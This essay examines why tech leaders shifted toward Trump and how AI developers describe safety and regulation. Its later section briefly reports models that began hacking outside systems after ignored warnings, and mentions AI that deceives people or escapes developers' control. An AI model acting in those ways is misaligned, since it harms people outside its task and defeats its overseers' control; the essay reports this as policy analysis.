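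She also argues that the backlash broke tech into many small movements with very different goals, from effective altruism to a family-minded "New Right". The people who went to work with Trump's White House belong to only one faction.

Asparouhova is less convincing when she uses the survey to argue that tech isn't libertarian. About 24% of founders agreed that the government should do nothing except provide national defence and police protection. She compares this with 44% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans in the general public, which makes founders look keen on government. But she leaves out Democratic donors, only 5% of whom agreed. Donors are the better comparison for people who finance campaigns, and next to them founders look fairly libertarian. Many people also probably didn't take the question literally, since it is hard to believe that 44% of ordinary Democrats wanted to abolish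 public schools and pensions.

Her main argument explains why the alliance could break, but not why it broke when it did. Most groups in a large party dislike some of its programme. Founders already wanted weaker unions and lighter regulation in early 2017, just after three-quarters of them had supported Clinton. Something must have made those disagreements matter more by 2024.

### How far the Democrats moved

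Malhotra points to the Biden administration's antitrust lawsuit against Google and to a Federal Trade Commission more willing to regulate the industry. Yet in the 2017 survey, most Democratic donors had predicted that technology entrepreneurs would gain influence in the party, and labour unions were among the groups they most often expected to lose it.

However, Republicans had also turned against the largest companies. Trump's first administration sued Google in October 2020, and the Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook that December. A founder who only wanted less antitrust enforcement had no obvious reason to prefer Trump in 2024.

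The Daily Economy's *Is Silicon Valley Shifting Right, Or Just Toward Power?*, a free-market essay from 2026, argues that the Democratic Party has "lurched dramatically left" over twenty years. It cites the success of democratic socialists in New York and Seattle, and proposals to tax wealth as well as income. But socialists won those cities' mayoral elections in November 2025, more than a year after Musk, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump. The essay also complains about lockdowns and speech codes, which fit the timing better but concern the left in general more than the party's plans for the industry.

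Other evidence that the Democrats changed has the same problem with timing. Political Wire's *Democrats’ Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes Michael Scherer of *The Atlantic*, who thinks hostility to data centres, AI and "tech oligarchs" defined the midterm campaign. Scherer dates the realignment from Trump's second inauguration, when some of the richest people in tech stood behind the president. The inauguration came six months after the endorsements, so the realignment can't have caused them. The endorsements, and the visits to Trump that followed, probably helped cause the Democrats' hostility.

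The party's leaders were also slower than its voters to turn against big technology companies. As late as September 2026, *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) described them as "remarkably reluctant" to take up the public's anger at these companies, except over data centres. By October, both parties were attacking data centres and the AI industry's influence, according to *Big Tech Has Become the 'Ubiquitous Villain' of the 2026 Midterms* (Common Dreams, 2026).

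The changed-parties explanation therefore works best for 2021 to 2024 and for people who cared most about start-ups, cryptocurrency and taxes on capital. Later Democratic hostility can explain why these people stayed away from the party, but not why they left.

### Two kinds of self-interest

Tech leaders may have chosen a party because it suited their business. Before an election, an investor may back the candidate who promises the better policies. After an election, a chief executive may try to please whoever won. Such an investor would likely stay with the Republicans for as long as they offer better terms, even when they lose, while the chief executive would likely switch sides each time power changes hands.

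Andreessen and Horowitz fit the description of the investor, and said so openly. In late 2023, their firm announced that its partners would start giving money to politicians they saw as "advancing technology", according to Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024). In *The Little Tech Agenda*, published on 5 July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz promised to back politicians who helped "Little Tech", their name for start-ups, and fight those who opposed it, regardless of party. They complained that regulators were trying to cripple the cryptocurrency industry, would soon do the same to AI, and were blocking large companies from buying start-ups. They also objected to Biden's proposed tax on unrealised capital gains, which are increases in the value of things a person still owns.

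Eleven days later, Horowitz and Andreessen compared the two candidates' policies on their podcast and endorsed Trump (*Trump Vs. Biden*, 2024). Horowitz said, "sorry Mom, I know you're going to be mad at me for this" (Hetzner, *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, 2024). Andreessen called the tax "the final straw".

The 25% tax would have applied to people worth more than $100 million. If a founder's shares rose from $200 million to $300 million in a year after a new round of investment, the tax on that gain would be $25 million, even though the founder had sold nothing and received no cash. Andreessen argued that founders would have to sell parts of their companies repeatedly to pay such bills, so people would take jobs at Google instead of starting companies, and venture capital would end.

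This was an exaggeration. Under the Treasury's published plan, people with more than 80% of their wealth in assets that don't trade on a market could have postponed the tax on those assets until they sold them, in return for an extra charge. Most founders also never come near the $100 million threshold. Andreessen replied that the threshold would fall over time and the rate would rise, which nobody can disprove. Founders in the 2017 survey supported higher taxes on large incomes, but a tax on shares they hadn't sold might have been much less popular.

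On cryptocurrency, they accused the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, of going beyond the law to crush an industry. Biden had also vetoed a bill that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' digital coins. Sherwood News quoted Andreessen calling Trump's plan "a flat-out blanket endorsement of the entire space". Hetzner notes that they left out that regulators became stricter after the exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud, and that venture firms helped start the run that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

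### The White House meeting on AI

In the July podcast, they also complained that Biden's executive order on AI would hand the technology to a few large companies, "an OPEC of AI". They said they had told White House officials that regulating AI as a technology might mean banning certain kinds of mathematics. By their account, the officials answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and was "absolutely capable of doing that again for AI".

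The anthropologist Roberto González, in *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants*, quotes a later and more dramatic version that Andreessen gave to the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in an interview. In this version, senior officials told Andreessen and Horowitz in May 2024 that the administration intended to choose two or three big companies and regulate them for the sake of national security. The two men walked out to the car park, looked at each other and said, "Yep, we're for Trump."

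Both versions come from Andreessen and his partner, who had by then chosen a political side. A sensible official might have mentioned nuclear secrecy as a warning about what governments can do, and an alarmed listener might have mistaken it for a plan. If the officials meant what Andreessen heard, the investors had good reason to worry, since their firm makes money from companies that would compete with the two or three chosen ones.

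Andreessen also gave different turning points in the two versions, naming the tax in July 2024 and the meeting in the later interview. People often have several reasons for a decision and can't say which was decisive. But because his answer changed, neither version is reliable evidence of what would have kept him a Democrat.

Andreessen also gives a third account, which isn't about policy. He told Douthat that Democrats and tech executives once had a "Deal" under which an entrepreneur could get rich, give the money away, support the fashionable liberal causes and die admired. In his view, privileged young people broke the Deal when the financial crisis and the Iraq war radicalised them, so that by 2013 new Harvard students thought capitalism and tech were evil. Business Insider reports a related complaint from the July podcast, that in the early 2010s he began to notice people criticising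 tech billionaires for giving to charity instead of paying more tax.

González calls the description of the Deal "cartoonish", since many executives gave to both parties and some were committed libertarians. The dates also fit Andreessen's account poorly, because he endorsed Clinton in 2016, three years after the students had supposedly turned against him. His resentment may have made the switch more likely, but it wasn't enough to cause it.

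### What self-interest can't explain

People with the same financial interests made different choices. John O'Farrell, a partner at Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, supported Harris. Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskovitz would have faced the same tax but kept giving to Democrats. Self-interest gave all these men a reason to consider Trump, but something else, such as their opinions of him, must have determined whether they acted on it.

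Musk's case shows how hard it can be to separate the explanations. In August 2021, Biden's White House invited three carmakers to celebrate electric vehicles and left out Tesla, which made more of them than anyone else in America. The three companies employed members of the United Auto Workers, while Tesla's workforce has no union. On the changed-parties explanation, Democratic leaders, who used to side with tech against labour, had now sided with labour. On the self-interest explanation, Musk learned that this administration would favour his competitors. He may also have felt insulted. Being left out of a ceremony does a company little harm, so hurt pride plausibly played a part, but it would not explain anyone else's shift.

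The Daily Economy offers a broader argument from self-interest. Software companies once needed little from the government, but AI companies need enormous amounts of electricity, and makers of rockets, cars and drones must deal with the same regulators as the rest of industry. According to the essay, Biden's administration and Democratic states accepted only wind and solar power, while Republicans promised to promote every kind of energy.

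The need for energy fits the change in what technology companies do, but it doesn't fit the list of people who changed sides in 2024. Google and Microsoft were building data centres as fast as they could, yet their heads endorsed nobody. The most vocal people to switch were venture investors, who don't run data centres themselves. Energy better explains why the large companies sought good relations with Trump after he won.

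### A right wing from the start

Some scholars doubt that views in Silicon Valley needed to change for the shift to happen. Becca Lewis, who studies far-right media, traces the Valley's right-wing ideas to the 1990s and earlier. González summarises her work on George Gilder, an investment guru who became known among Reagan-era conservatives for attacking feminism. Gilder presented high-tech entrepreneurs as the hope of the American economy and of masculinity, and he was popular with technology executives and investors during the first internet boom. The journalist Michael Malone responded at the time: "Forget digital utopia, we could be headed for technofascism."

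In This Is Hell!'s interview *How Technofacism is Rooted in Silicon Valley*, Lewis says that people usually blame the industry's problems with race and gender on unconscious bias. She also found worked-out ideologies that deliberately reject feminism and racial equality and hold that powerful individual men should be in charge.

González connects this history to two recent writers. Curtis Yarvin thinks American democracy has failed and should be replaced by something like a monarchy. Balaji Srinivasan, a former general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wants technologists to build their own states. Andreessen Horowitz and a fund created by Peter Thiel invested in Yarvin's software company. But these investments don't show that the investors accept his political theory, and González concedes that Thiel, Andreessen and Musk have not openly embraced Yarvin's attacks on democracy.

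Lewis and González show that the Valley had a right wing long before 2020. In the 2017 survey, 14% of founders called themselves Republicans. Writing about the 2024 election, Fortune (2024) suggests that the split in the Valley may always have existed "below the surface". This long-standing minority can't explain why people outside it changed sides, though it can explain why they found allies, arguments and magazines already there when they did.

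González writes that most tech leaders, including Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai and Sam Altman, acted from "opportunism – and fear" rather than ideology. In autumn 2025, he predicted that public anger might make at least some of them "change their tune".

### Class conflict

In *Class Struggle and the New Tech Right*, published by the left-wing press Verso nine days after the midterms, Justin Gilmore rejects greed as an explanation. He recalls Biden's promise to rich donors that "nothing would fundamentally change" and argues that if the Democrats posed no threat to billionaires' wealth, they had no financial reason to leave the party. He attributes the split in the tech elite to class struggle instead.

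Biden made that promise in June 2019, while running for the nomination. By 2024 his administration was proposing the tax that Andreessen called the final straw, so greed, or at least concern for one's own property, remains a plausible explanation.

The class explanation has better support than this argument suggests. It holds that owners move right when employees threaten their control of the company. Employees at Google and elsewhere challenged their bosses between 2017 and 2020, and Coinbase banned workplace politics soon afterwards. When Andreessen complains about "the kids", he is partly describing the people technology companies hire. If the explanation is right, leaders and staff should also diverge politically, and the donation records show that they did.

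The timing is a problem for the class explanation, because bosses had largely won their conflict with workers by 2024. The layoffs that began in 2022 had already weakened their staff. Owners who feared their workers had less to fear when they endorsed Trump than at any time in the previous five years. They may have wanted revenge or a guarantee that the workers' power would not come back, but the explanation needs evidence of that. Dislike of unions cannot explain the shift by itself, since founders disliked them just as much when they supported Clinton.

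### After the midterms

On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress, partly because voters were angry about data centres and afraid of AI. From January, Democratic committee chairs would be able to issue subpoenas. Passantino quotes Senator Ed Markey saying on election night that new forests would be needed for all the paper.

Alex Karp of Palantir moved furthest. In the *Politico* interview published eight days after the vote, he said he had been a Democrat his whole life and that Palantir's products were "essentially progressive". Political Wire's *The Tech Right Pivots Left* (2026) quotes *Politico*'s report that Karp thought Democrats had "absolutely" corrected enough to win back his support in 2028. *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Says He Is Open To Backing Democrats* (Pequeño, 2026) reports his condition that the candidate not belong to the Democratic Socialists of America. Even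 the conservative Washington Examiner presented the interview as a move away from the president (Zimmermann, 2026, *Palantir CEO Alex Karp signals shift away from Trump*).

Karp had also supported Trump financially, giving $1 million to MAGA Inc. in 2024 (Zhang, 2026, *Alex Karp Says Palantir Is “Progressive” Now, Months After Fascist Manifesto*). In the spring of 2026, he cheerfully told CNBC that Palantir's AI would reduce the power of "highly educated, often female voters, who vote mostly Democrat". *Politico* reported that Palantir had also just hired Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator, to advise it before possible congressional investigations (quoted in Hilden, 2026, *Eyes roll as 'anti-woke' CEO 'backpedals' on Trump to declare himself Dem*).

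Other moves are harder to interpret:

- Meta parted with Joel Kaplan in late October, before the vote but when a Democratic victory already looked likely.
- Kalshi, a company that lets people bet on events, dropped Donald Trump Jr. as an adviser. It blamed his venture firm's investment in a competitor, but that investment dated from August.
- Altman wrote on election night that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence". The post mentioned no party.
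- Musk deleted a post that had urged his followers to "Vote red today!"

Political Wire's *Silicon Valley's Trump-Era Playbook Is Falling Apart* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that some tech leaders were planning a "dramatic shift in strategy". People who had changed their beliefs would be unlikely to call the result a strategy.

Self-interest that follows power best predicts these moves, especially Karp's. Palantir has billions of dollars in federal contracts and helped the government deport immigrants, so it has more to fear from a Democratic Congress than most companies. González's prediction from a year earlier also came true, at least for Karp.

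The changed-views explanation fits Karp's reversal poorly. If Covid, race and speech had moved him to the right, an election eight days earlier shouldn't have moved him back. The changed-parties explanation also fits poorly, although Karp himself appealed to it when he said the Democrats had corrected themselves. The party had become more hostile on technology during 2026. Karp could reply that he meant other issues, such as immigration or what he calls "wokeness", but the party's socialist wing, which he rejects, had just won the mayor's office in Los Angeles, a year after winning New York's.

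Some evidence counts in Karp's favour. In a 2025 interview, before the midterms, he was already calling his "extreme skepticism" about immigration a progressive position. He says that his donations are "equal Democrat, Republican", although he declined to give details. He also says that he criticised Trump's deportations in private before Trump admitted that they may have been "too tough". So his politics may always have been mixed, and he may have emphasised whichever part suited the moment. That would still be opportunistic in what he says, but it wouldn't require him to have changed his beliefs twice.

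### Who did not move

Despite its title, *Tech CEOs Bow Down to Their Democratic Overlords* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that many tech leaders were unusually quiet after the elections. Musk removed one post but announced no new respect for Democrats. Neither Tangermann nor Passantino reports that Andreessen, Horowitz, Thiel or David Sacks changed their views.

An investor who chose Trump for his policies would probably have made no announcement, because Democrats in Congress still wanted stricter rules for AI and higher taxes on wealth, and Trump could still veto their bills. But the silence is weak evidence for any explanation, since it also fits a sincere conversion to the right or caution in the first two weeks.

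The contrast between Karp and Andreessen suggests that no single explanation fits everyone. The head of a company that sells to the government must deal with whoever is in office, while an investor with a ten-year fund can wait for the next election. That difference between large firms and venture investors existed long before 2024, and it may explain the timing of their statements better than their beliefs do.

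However, a few statements made within a few days don't provide a good test. Karp gives up nothing by calling himself a progressive, and he can stop at any time. Large donations to Democrats in 2028, when nobody knows who will win, would be better evidence that he has shifted politically. So would a refusal to renew Palantir's work for the immigration authorities under a president who still wanted it.

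### Repeating the 2017 survey

A new survey of founders would separate the three explanations better than interviews do. Each explanation implies a different pattern of answers, and founders answering in confidence would have nothing to gain from pleasing either party.

| Main cause of the shift | Views on redistribution and social issues | Views on regulation | Party support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed views | More conservative than in 2017 | The same or more conservative | Fewer Democrats |
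| Changed parties | The same | The same | Fewer Democrats |
| Choosing the best policies for business | The same | More hostile to rules for the founder's own industry than for others | Depends on what each party offers that industry |
| Following whoever holds power | The same | The same | Little change in private, whatever leaders say in public |

The researchers would need to find as many of the original 691 respondents as they could. A fresh sample alone might mislead them, because the AI boom has brought in many new founders. In 2017, 61% of founders called themselves Democrats. Suppose a new survey found 50%. If half of today's founders were newcomers, and 39% of the newcomers were Democrats, the veterans could still be 61% Democratic, and the overall share would have fallen by 11 percentage points without anyone changing parties.

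A repeat survey should also include venture investors, whom the first survey didn't sample, and ask about taxes on unrealised gains and rules for AI. The question about florists would be worth keeping, because if founders still defended florists' holiday prices as readily as their own, that would suggest they still believed in markets. Some of the Stanford students who answered in 2018 have probably started companies by now, so surveying them again could show whether becoming employers had changed their minds about unions.

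## How AI developers describe safety and regulation

AI developers have changed how they talk about safety over several years and in more than one direction. The changes are hard to follow because "safety" covers work as different as stopping a chatbot from insulting its users and trying to prevent a future AI from seizing power.

A hypothetical law can illustrate how people describe AI regulation. It would require developers of very powerful models to test, before release, whether the models could help someone make a biological weapon.

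### Six ways of presenting safety

Some people present safety as a shared technical risk. They argue that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliable, that a failure could hurt everyone, and that developers should therefore work on the problem together. On this view, the weapons test is useful research. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "an open research question".

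Other developers present safety as an obstacle to innovation, because testing delays good products and takes up engineers' time. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, quotes a 2025 example from Google's Sundar Pichai: "Successful policy addresses risks, without stymying innovation, progress and the positive impacts."

People who suspect regulatory capture think large firms want rules because the rules will hurt smaller competitors. Vice President J.D. Vance made this argument in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would benefit the public or the incumbent.

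Some on the right see "safety" as a euphemism for left-wing censorship and for training models to repeat progressive opinions. They seldom object to testing models for weapons risks, but they may distrust the people who run the tests. Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", is the clearest official example of this view.

AI developers sometimes also describe safety as a matter of national security, where the main danger is that hostile states or terrorists will gain an advantage. Altman made this argument in *The Washington Post* in July 2024, when he asked whether democracies or authoritarian governments would control AI.

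Finally, safety can be a reason for common limits. Developers agree to stop at a set point until they have adequate safeguards, and the weapons test is used to decide who may continue. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman gave human control as a reason "to place limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

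AI developers often combine these arguments. In the same essay, Altman and Brockman praise competition, discuss countries' security interests and say it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

National security is the most flexible of the six because it can justify both speed and caution. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported that the 2025 AI Action Plan presented winning the AI race as a national security imperative. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) touted agreements to put eight companies' AI on the military's classified networks. But security also gave the administration a reason to review powerful models. The administration wrote a voluntary framework for these reviews to support an executive order of 2 June 2026, and kept the text confidential. In September, *Coalition Letter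 re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it.

### "Doomers", "decels" and Little Tech

In this dispute, a "doomer" is someone who expects AI to cause a catastrophe. The word began as internet slang for people who had given up on the future. Effective accelerationists call someone who wants to slow AI down a "decel", short for "decelerationist". The word's resemblance to "incel" probably helps it work as an insult.

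A person can be a "doomer" without being a "decel", and vice versa. A researcher who sees a 20% chance of disaster but thinks a pause would only help China is a doomer but not a decel. Someone who wants to halt data centres because of electricity prices is a decel but may never have thought about human extinction. For years, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of grave dangers while building AI as fast as his competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he complains that people accuse his company of "doomerism", then argues that developers must slow down. That argument makes him a decel in the literal sense, regardless of how likely he thinks disaster is.

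Critics who care most about present harms fit neither label. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute warns of extinction and wants a way to halt AI development worldwide. Marc Andreessen's manifesto represents the accelerationists. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) worries about surveillance, exploited workers and racial bias, and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems.

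Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three camps treat the future of AI as predetermined, which leaves little room for practical regulation. But they also find that DAIR does not regard AI as inevitable and thinks people can reshape or reject it, which contradicts their conclusion. They use only one text per camp, which is little evidence for a conclusion about whole movements. Their comparison still shows why "doomer" is a poor name for everyone who wants regulation.

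Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's *Little Tech Agenda* of July 2024 made a different argument against rules, that they hurt start-ups. The economic point is sound. If the weapons test costs $2 million a year, it takes a fifth of the revenue of a $10 million company but only 0.01% of the revenue of a $20 billion one. A rule can avoid this by exempting small companies or by covering only the most powerful models, as the imaginary law does. Under that law, a start-up would pay for the test only if it built such a model, which would itself cost far more than $2 million.

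The phrase "Little Tech" also makes Andreessen and Horowitz's own firm look better. The firm invests in start-ups, but Pérez-Urbina includes it among the venture firms with stakes in the leading AI developers. Its interests therefore lie partly with Little Tech and partly with the companies that Little Tech supposedly needs protection from.

### Sam Altman before the Senate

On 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong", and asked the senators to regulate it. He wanted a new agency to license the most capable models and outside experts to audit them. The agency could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards.

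The essay he published with Brockman and Sutskever six days later went further, suggesting that developers might agree to limit how fast AI capability grows each year. The three also wanted an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, to inspect the most powerful AI projects and restrict their use. But they thought smaller projects should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". They didn't want the authority to decide what an AI may say, so two years before Trump's order they had separated the danger of superintelligence from arguments about censorship.

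Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing on winning the AI race. Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chairman, asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe and require companies to get government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He wanted a single, light federal approach and did not renew his call for a licensing agency.

A licence is a kind of prior approval, so Altman was condemning something close to what he had once proposed. He could reply that he had wanted licences only for the most capable models, while Cruz was asking about heavy regulation of the whole industry. Competition had also become tougher since 2023, especially after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025. Still, if Altman continued to favour licences for the most dangerous models, he had an obvious chance to say so.

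Altman's language about regulation changed more between the two hearings than OpenAI's behaviour did. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had already lobbied European officials to soften their AI law while Altman was touring the world and calling for regulation.

### What companies told the White House in 2025

In February 2025, Trump's science office invited comments on its upcoming AI Action Plan, which was meant to strengthen American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. The request's wording gave companies good reason to describe rules as burdens.

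Google complained in its submission that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". In an article five years earlier, Pichai had explained why Google thought governments needed to regulate AI, and had written that good rules would consider "safety, explainability, fairness and accountability". He had also warned against excessive regulation in 2020, so the submission changed Google's emphasis rather than reversing its position.

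OpenAI's position shifted further. In 2023, Altman wanted a federal agency with the power to shut a model down. OpenAI later proposed a voluntary partnership in which companies would work with federal officials on security and receive protection from state AI laws in return. It also wrote at length about freedom and competition with China.

Anthropic changed the least. It asked the government to expand its ability to test models for national security risks and to tighten export controls on advanced chips. Amodei had made similar requests in Senate testimony in July 2023, when he called for securing the AI supply chain and for testing and auditing powerful models. National security was already one of his reasons for testing, and by 2025 it was the most prominent reason the company gave.

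The submissions are better evidence of what companies thought would persuade Trump's officials than of what anyone believed. But Anthropic asked the same administration for more testing, so the political climate didn't force Google and OpenAI to complain about regulation.

### The government's new vocabulary

Vance's Paris speech set the tone for the administration. He told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also objected to foreign rules on American companies, ideological bias in AI and the use of AI by authoritarian states. He acknowledged that some safety concerns remained. A year later, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the head of Trump's science office described the speech as an attempt to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity".

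In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Biden administration had created the institute in 2023 to test advanced models. Lutnick said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", although the institute had no power to regulate, and OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to its tests voluntarily. The renamed center kept much of the same work, including testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

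Trump signed the "woke AI" order the following month. It covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Suppliers must aim for "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion as a threat to accurate AI, and cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders when it generated pictures of them.

The complaint had a basis. In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of racially diverse Nazi-era soldiers, and Pichai called its responses unacceptable. Google had tried to stop the model from picturing only white people and had overcorrected. But that mistake has little to do with whether a model can help make a weapon or escape its developers' control. Elon Musk had tried to connect political bias to these dangers in December 2022, when he wrote that training AI to be woke, and therefore to lie, was "deadly".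 A model that learns to deceive people could be dangerous, but so could one that learns to flatter conservatives.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay in which he called powerful AI "a real and mysterious creature" and admitted he was afraid of it. David Sacks, an investor and Trump's adviser on AI, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state rules that he thought were damaging start-ups. Two days later he added that Anthropic wanted to bring in "woke AI" through Democratic states.

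Amodei answered on 21 October that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things and had a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million. He wrote that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". He added that the California safety law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

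The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted to crush start-ups, but it doesn't rule out regulatory capture. If a law covers two large developers and one already does all the required tests, the law costs that company almost nothing, while its rival has to hire people and delay its products. Anthropic had built its reputation on such tests, so it could gain from the law even if no start-up was hurt.

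Sacks still had to show that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to get this advantage. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in the 1980s that bans on Sunday alcohol sales suited both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold more when the shops were shut. Andreessen used the comparison against AI safety advocates in 2023. But the Baptists could have been right about alcohol even though the bootleggers profited, and a company can believe a rule is needed and also profit from it.

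### A study of fourteen texts

Pérez-Urbina, a researcher at Cambridge, tried to measure how AI leaders write about technology. He chose 19 powerful people, mostly heads of AI companies and partners in large venture firms, and found 32 articles, blog posts and book chapters by them from 2017 onwards. He then took two texts from each of the seven who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Pichai, Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja.

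He looked for what he calls the "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine", an excessive trust in technology's ability to solve social problems. He labelled sentences for or against it, counted the labels per 1,000 words, and gave some labels double weight. The score is

adherence = points for − points against

In his example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that treat technology as the engine of progress, worth two points each, and four that overvalue efficiency, worth one point each. Per 1,000 words, that is (3 × 2) + (2 × 1) = 8 points. Adding two points for how the text answers worries about AI and subtracting five points against the doctrine gives a score of 5.

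He found wide differences between authors. Andreessen's texts were strongly and one-sidedly in favour, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were the most strongly against. Ten of the fourteen texts combined a promise of a wonderful future with a claim that technology drives progress. Thirteen acknowledged risks and then justified them, played them down or offered a technical solution. The exception, Andreessen's manifesto, acknowledged no risks.

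Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. Pichai moved from slightly against the doctrine in 2020 to strongly for it in 2025, and Khosla moved from neutral in 2017 to strongly for it in 2024. Pérez-Urbina attributes the general rise to impressive new models, a rush of investment, rivalry with China and a reaction against the safety debate of 2023.

Seven people are too few to establish a trend. If each author's score were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the seven would rise 23% of the time. The texts also differ in subject. Amodei's first text is about a policy for controlling dangerous models and his second is about diseases that AI might cure, so his score could have risen without any change in his views. Altman's score rose sharply between two texts he published a few months apart in 2024. Pérez-Urbina warns that such differences may reflect the audience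 or the occasion.

For anyone interested in safety, a more serious problem is that the scoring system counts safety research as a symptom of the doctrine he is criticising, when such research may be exactly what the danger requires. An author who acknowledges a risk earns one point against the doctrine, but proposing a technical solution earns two points for it. A developer who writes that AI is dangerous and that more research on controlling it is needed is therefore scored as a believer in technological supremacy, while someone who asks for a licensing law earns points against the doctrine.

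Pérez-Urbina also counts the fact that 18 of the 19 people did not sign a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training as evidence of their distance from the safety debate. But two months later several of them, including Altman and Amodei, signed another statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The study is more useful as a record of how these people argue than as a measure of how much they worry. It excludes speeches, interviews and short posts, which leaves out Musk, and Pérez-Urbina collected the texts in March 2025, before the renewed calls for restraint.

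### The White House Accord

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in mid-September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, and that developers needed to slow down so that work on the risks could keep up. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk responded favourably.

Karpf, a long-time critic of tech leaders' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. It is easier for a company to praise restraint when it is ahead than when it is falling behind.

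OpenAI also asked for common rules. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September, called for shared measurements and incident reports, with the United States in the lead.

On 29 September, the heads of the leading AI companies met Trump at the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. The one-page document promises "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary.

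Sacks and Amodei, opponents a year earlier, both welcomed the accord but read it differently. Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei called the accord only "a start". Both readings fit the text because it mentions future "laws or regulations" without committing anyone to them. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

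The accord looks like a change from Vance's speech in Paris, which was about opportunity, because the administration was now asking companies for audits. But it still avoided government intervention. Basu summarises its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Nvidia's Jensen Huang said "safety is how trust is earned", and Mark Zuckerberg talked about public confidence. Both presented safety as a way to help sell the technology, an argument a company could make without fearing superintelligence.

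Basu writes that *The New York Times* revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Companies that promise to police themselves rely on this kind of warning.

### Limits on superintelligence

The proposals in November were more specific. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted AI companies to adopt limits based on a common measure called perplexity. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. If a model looks at N pieces of text and gives the correct next pieces the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

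loss = −(ln p₁ + ... + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, while a better model that gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. A limit would forbid developers to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own figures, although they gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for accepting this real disadvantage. He quoted a researcher who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to computing power, because AI now advances largely by using computing power more efficiently.

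Altman and Brockman took up the idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) notes that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

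In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, Downes (2026) called the essay's principle a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, because it doesn't give a number for the limit and so wouldn't slow anyone. But the criticism is too harsh on the principle, since a speed limit that will rise once workers have repaired the road still slows drivers until then.

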